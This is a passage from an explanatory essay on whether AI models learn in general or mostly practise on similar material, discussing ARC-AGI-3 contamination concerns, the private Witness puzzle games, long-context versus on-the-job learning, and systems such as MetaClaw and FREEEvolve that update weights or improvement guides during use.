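The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough. A developer could still train a model on a very large number of games in the same format. The Foundation tries to keep systems prepared specifically for the test out of its official results, but outsiders can't inspect commercial models' training data.

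The Foundation believes that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, a new one may be close to one the model has already solved. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test in which Gemini 3 reasoned that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. That is the standard color code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The model must have seen ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much that material helped.

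Opus 5 made the first big advance on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its results with those on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

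In one of Ning's games, which had common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It can't have learned them from playing, so it must have recognised the type of game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre.

Greg Kamradt, a co-creator of ARC-AGI-3, replied that poor performance on one unusual game may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite doing far worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by a smaller amount.

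The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. Practice on similar games would produce a large gain on the well-known test and a smaller one on the private test. But Witness may be harder to improve on, and the two tests don't share a scale. These results are also for Opus 5, so they don't explain how Astra reached its much higher score.

A better test would use games in a new format, written after the models had finished training. Older and newer models would play them with the same kind of memory, and researchers would count the actions each model needed. If the newer models had become better learners in general, their advantage should persist in the new format and shrink only slowly as the games became less familiar. If they had mainly practised on similar games, most of the advantage should disappear.

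Developers could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model, one without game-like data. They could also test learning on subjects unrelated to games, such as an invented grammar, where faster learning would be hard to attribute to practice on puzzles.

ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim it has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize will announce the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entrants must run their systems offline on one graphics processor, so the results will probably be more informative about small specialised systems than about the largest models.

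### Minutes and months

People typically spent seven or eight minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game. AdA's training and tests covered a similar span, and the longest memory its developers tried held at most 4,200 observations, or about nine minutes of play. But much human learning takes months, as when a new employee learns how a company works, which colleagues to ask and which mistakes to avoid.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of this kind of learning is a major obstacle to replacing human workers with language models. Like Byrnes, he noted that a model loses a correction when the conversation ends, whereas a person can build on it for years. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

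Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a more basic objection in an interview with Patel that year. He said that language models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas animals learn from the results of their actions. He expects intelligent systems to learn continually from their own experience, with no separate training phase. On this view, in-context learning differs in kind from the learning that is needed, because the model's weights never change in response to its successes and failures.

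Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic about existing methods. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that broad training combined with learning in a long context may be enough for much valuable work, even if models never learn on the job as people do. He also thought developers might solve the problem of learning on the job fairly soon.

Context length matters a great deal here. A million-token context can hold roughly 750,000 words of English, or about six days of reading at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. It can't hold months of experience unless the model summarises it.

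The experiments with AdA and GPT-5.6 Sol give Amodei's position some support. AdA adapted better when it had a longer memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol played better when it could keep and summarise its reasoning. Both results suggest that poor memory can make a capable learner look worse than it is. But a summary has to leave things out, and these may include details that will matter six months later. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether what a model has learned accumulates or gets lost in successive summaries.

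### Updating the weights during use

A model can also store what it learns in its weights while people are using it. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this with written notes. Its assistant, which edits files and runs commands on a computer, learns at two speeds.

1. When it fails at several tasks, a language model studies the failures and writes general instructions, such as checking that a file path is correct before reading the file. The assistant can use these straight away.
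2. When the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

The second process uses only tasks the assistant attempted after the latest instructions took effect. Otherwise, training would penalise the model for mistakes the instructions had already corrected. MAML applies the same principle by measuring the loss after the inner step.

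Xia and colleagues tested the system over 44 simulated workdays with 934 questions. The full system raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, a language model from Moonshot AI, from 21.4% to 40.6%, almost matching GPT-5.2, a stronger model, without the system. The written instructions alone improved accuracy by at most a relative 32%, which would have taken Kimi-K2.5 to about 28%. Most of Kimi-K2.5's gain therefore seems to have come from updating the weights.

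This shows that an assistant can accumulate useful experience without its developer retraining it from scratch. But the workdays were simulated and followed consistent rules, so one day's experience was more useful the next day than it might be in a real office. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the assistant became a better learner. For that, researchers would need to find that it mastered a new kind of task after fewer failures at the end than at the beginning.

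Updating a model's weights, unlike having it keep notes, risks making it worse at learning. Elhady and colleagues found that training a model on Basque text alone could quickly damage its ability to learn from examples. An assistant that trains every night on one person's work might likewise become better at that work but worse at learning anything else, unless its developers mix in other data.

### Improvement procedures that transfer

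A system can also learn how to improve other systems. In *FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent improves another by changing the prompts, instructions and software around its language model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It runs the other agent on some tasks, examines its failures, makes changes and tests again.

The improving agent follows a written guide to making improvements, with advice on matters such as which tasks to test, when to repeat a measurement and when to stop. An outer loop improves the guide by trying different versions and judging each one by the agents it helps produce. This is meta-learning with a text file in place of weights.

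Kong and colleagues tested the final agents on held-out tasks from four benchmarks. With the original handwritten guide, the improving agent raised a new agent's score by at most 1.1 percentage points. With the learned guides, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 points. A guide that a language model had rewritten without any experience did less well than the learned guides on all four benchmarks.

The researchers then took a guide learned on τ³-bench, where agents hold conversations and look up information, and used it unchanged on the ARC tests.

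| Benchmark | Agent before improvement | After improvement with the τ³-bench guide |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 55.4% | 64.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The transferred guide worked at least as well as guides learned on the ARC tests. Conversations and grid puzzles have little in common, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a learned method of improvement can carry over to a different kind of task. It fits the idea that some methods of learning, such as designing experiments well, are useful in every domain.

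But the improving agent was already a capable model, and its training data presumably included a lot about how to run experiments. The guide may have helped it use this knowledge more consistently without teaching it anything new. The researchers also ran each search only once, so another run might have produced a better or worse guide. All four benchmarks score an agent's work automatically, which gives the improving agent clear feedback on every change. Byrnes's mathematicians, locked in a building without new data, have to judge for themselves which ideas are worth pursuing, as would an agent improving its work in most subjects.
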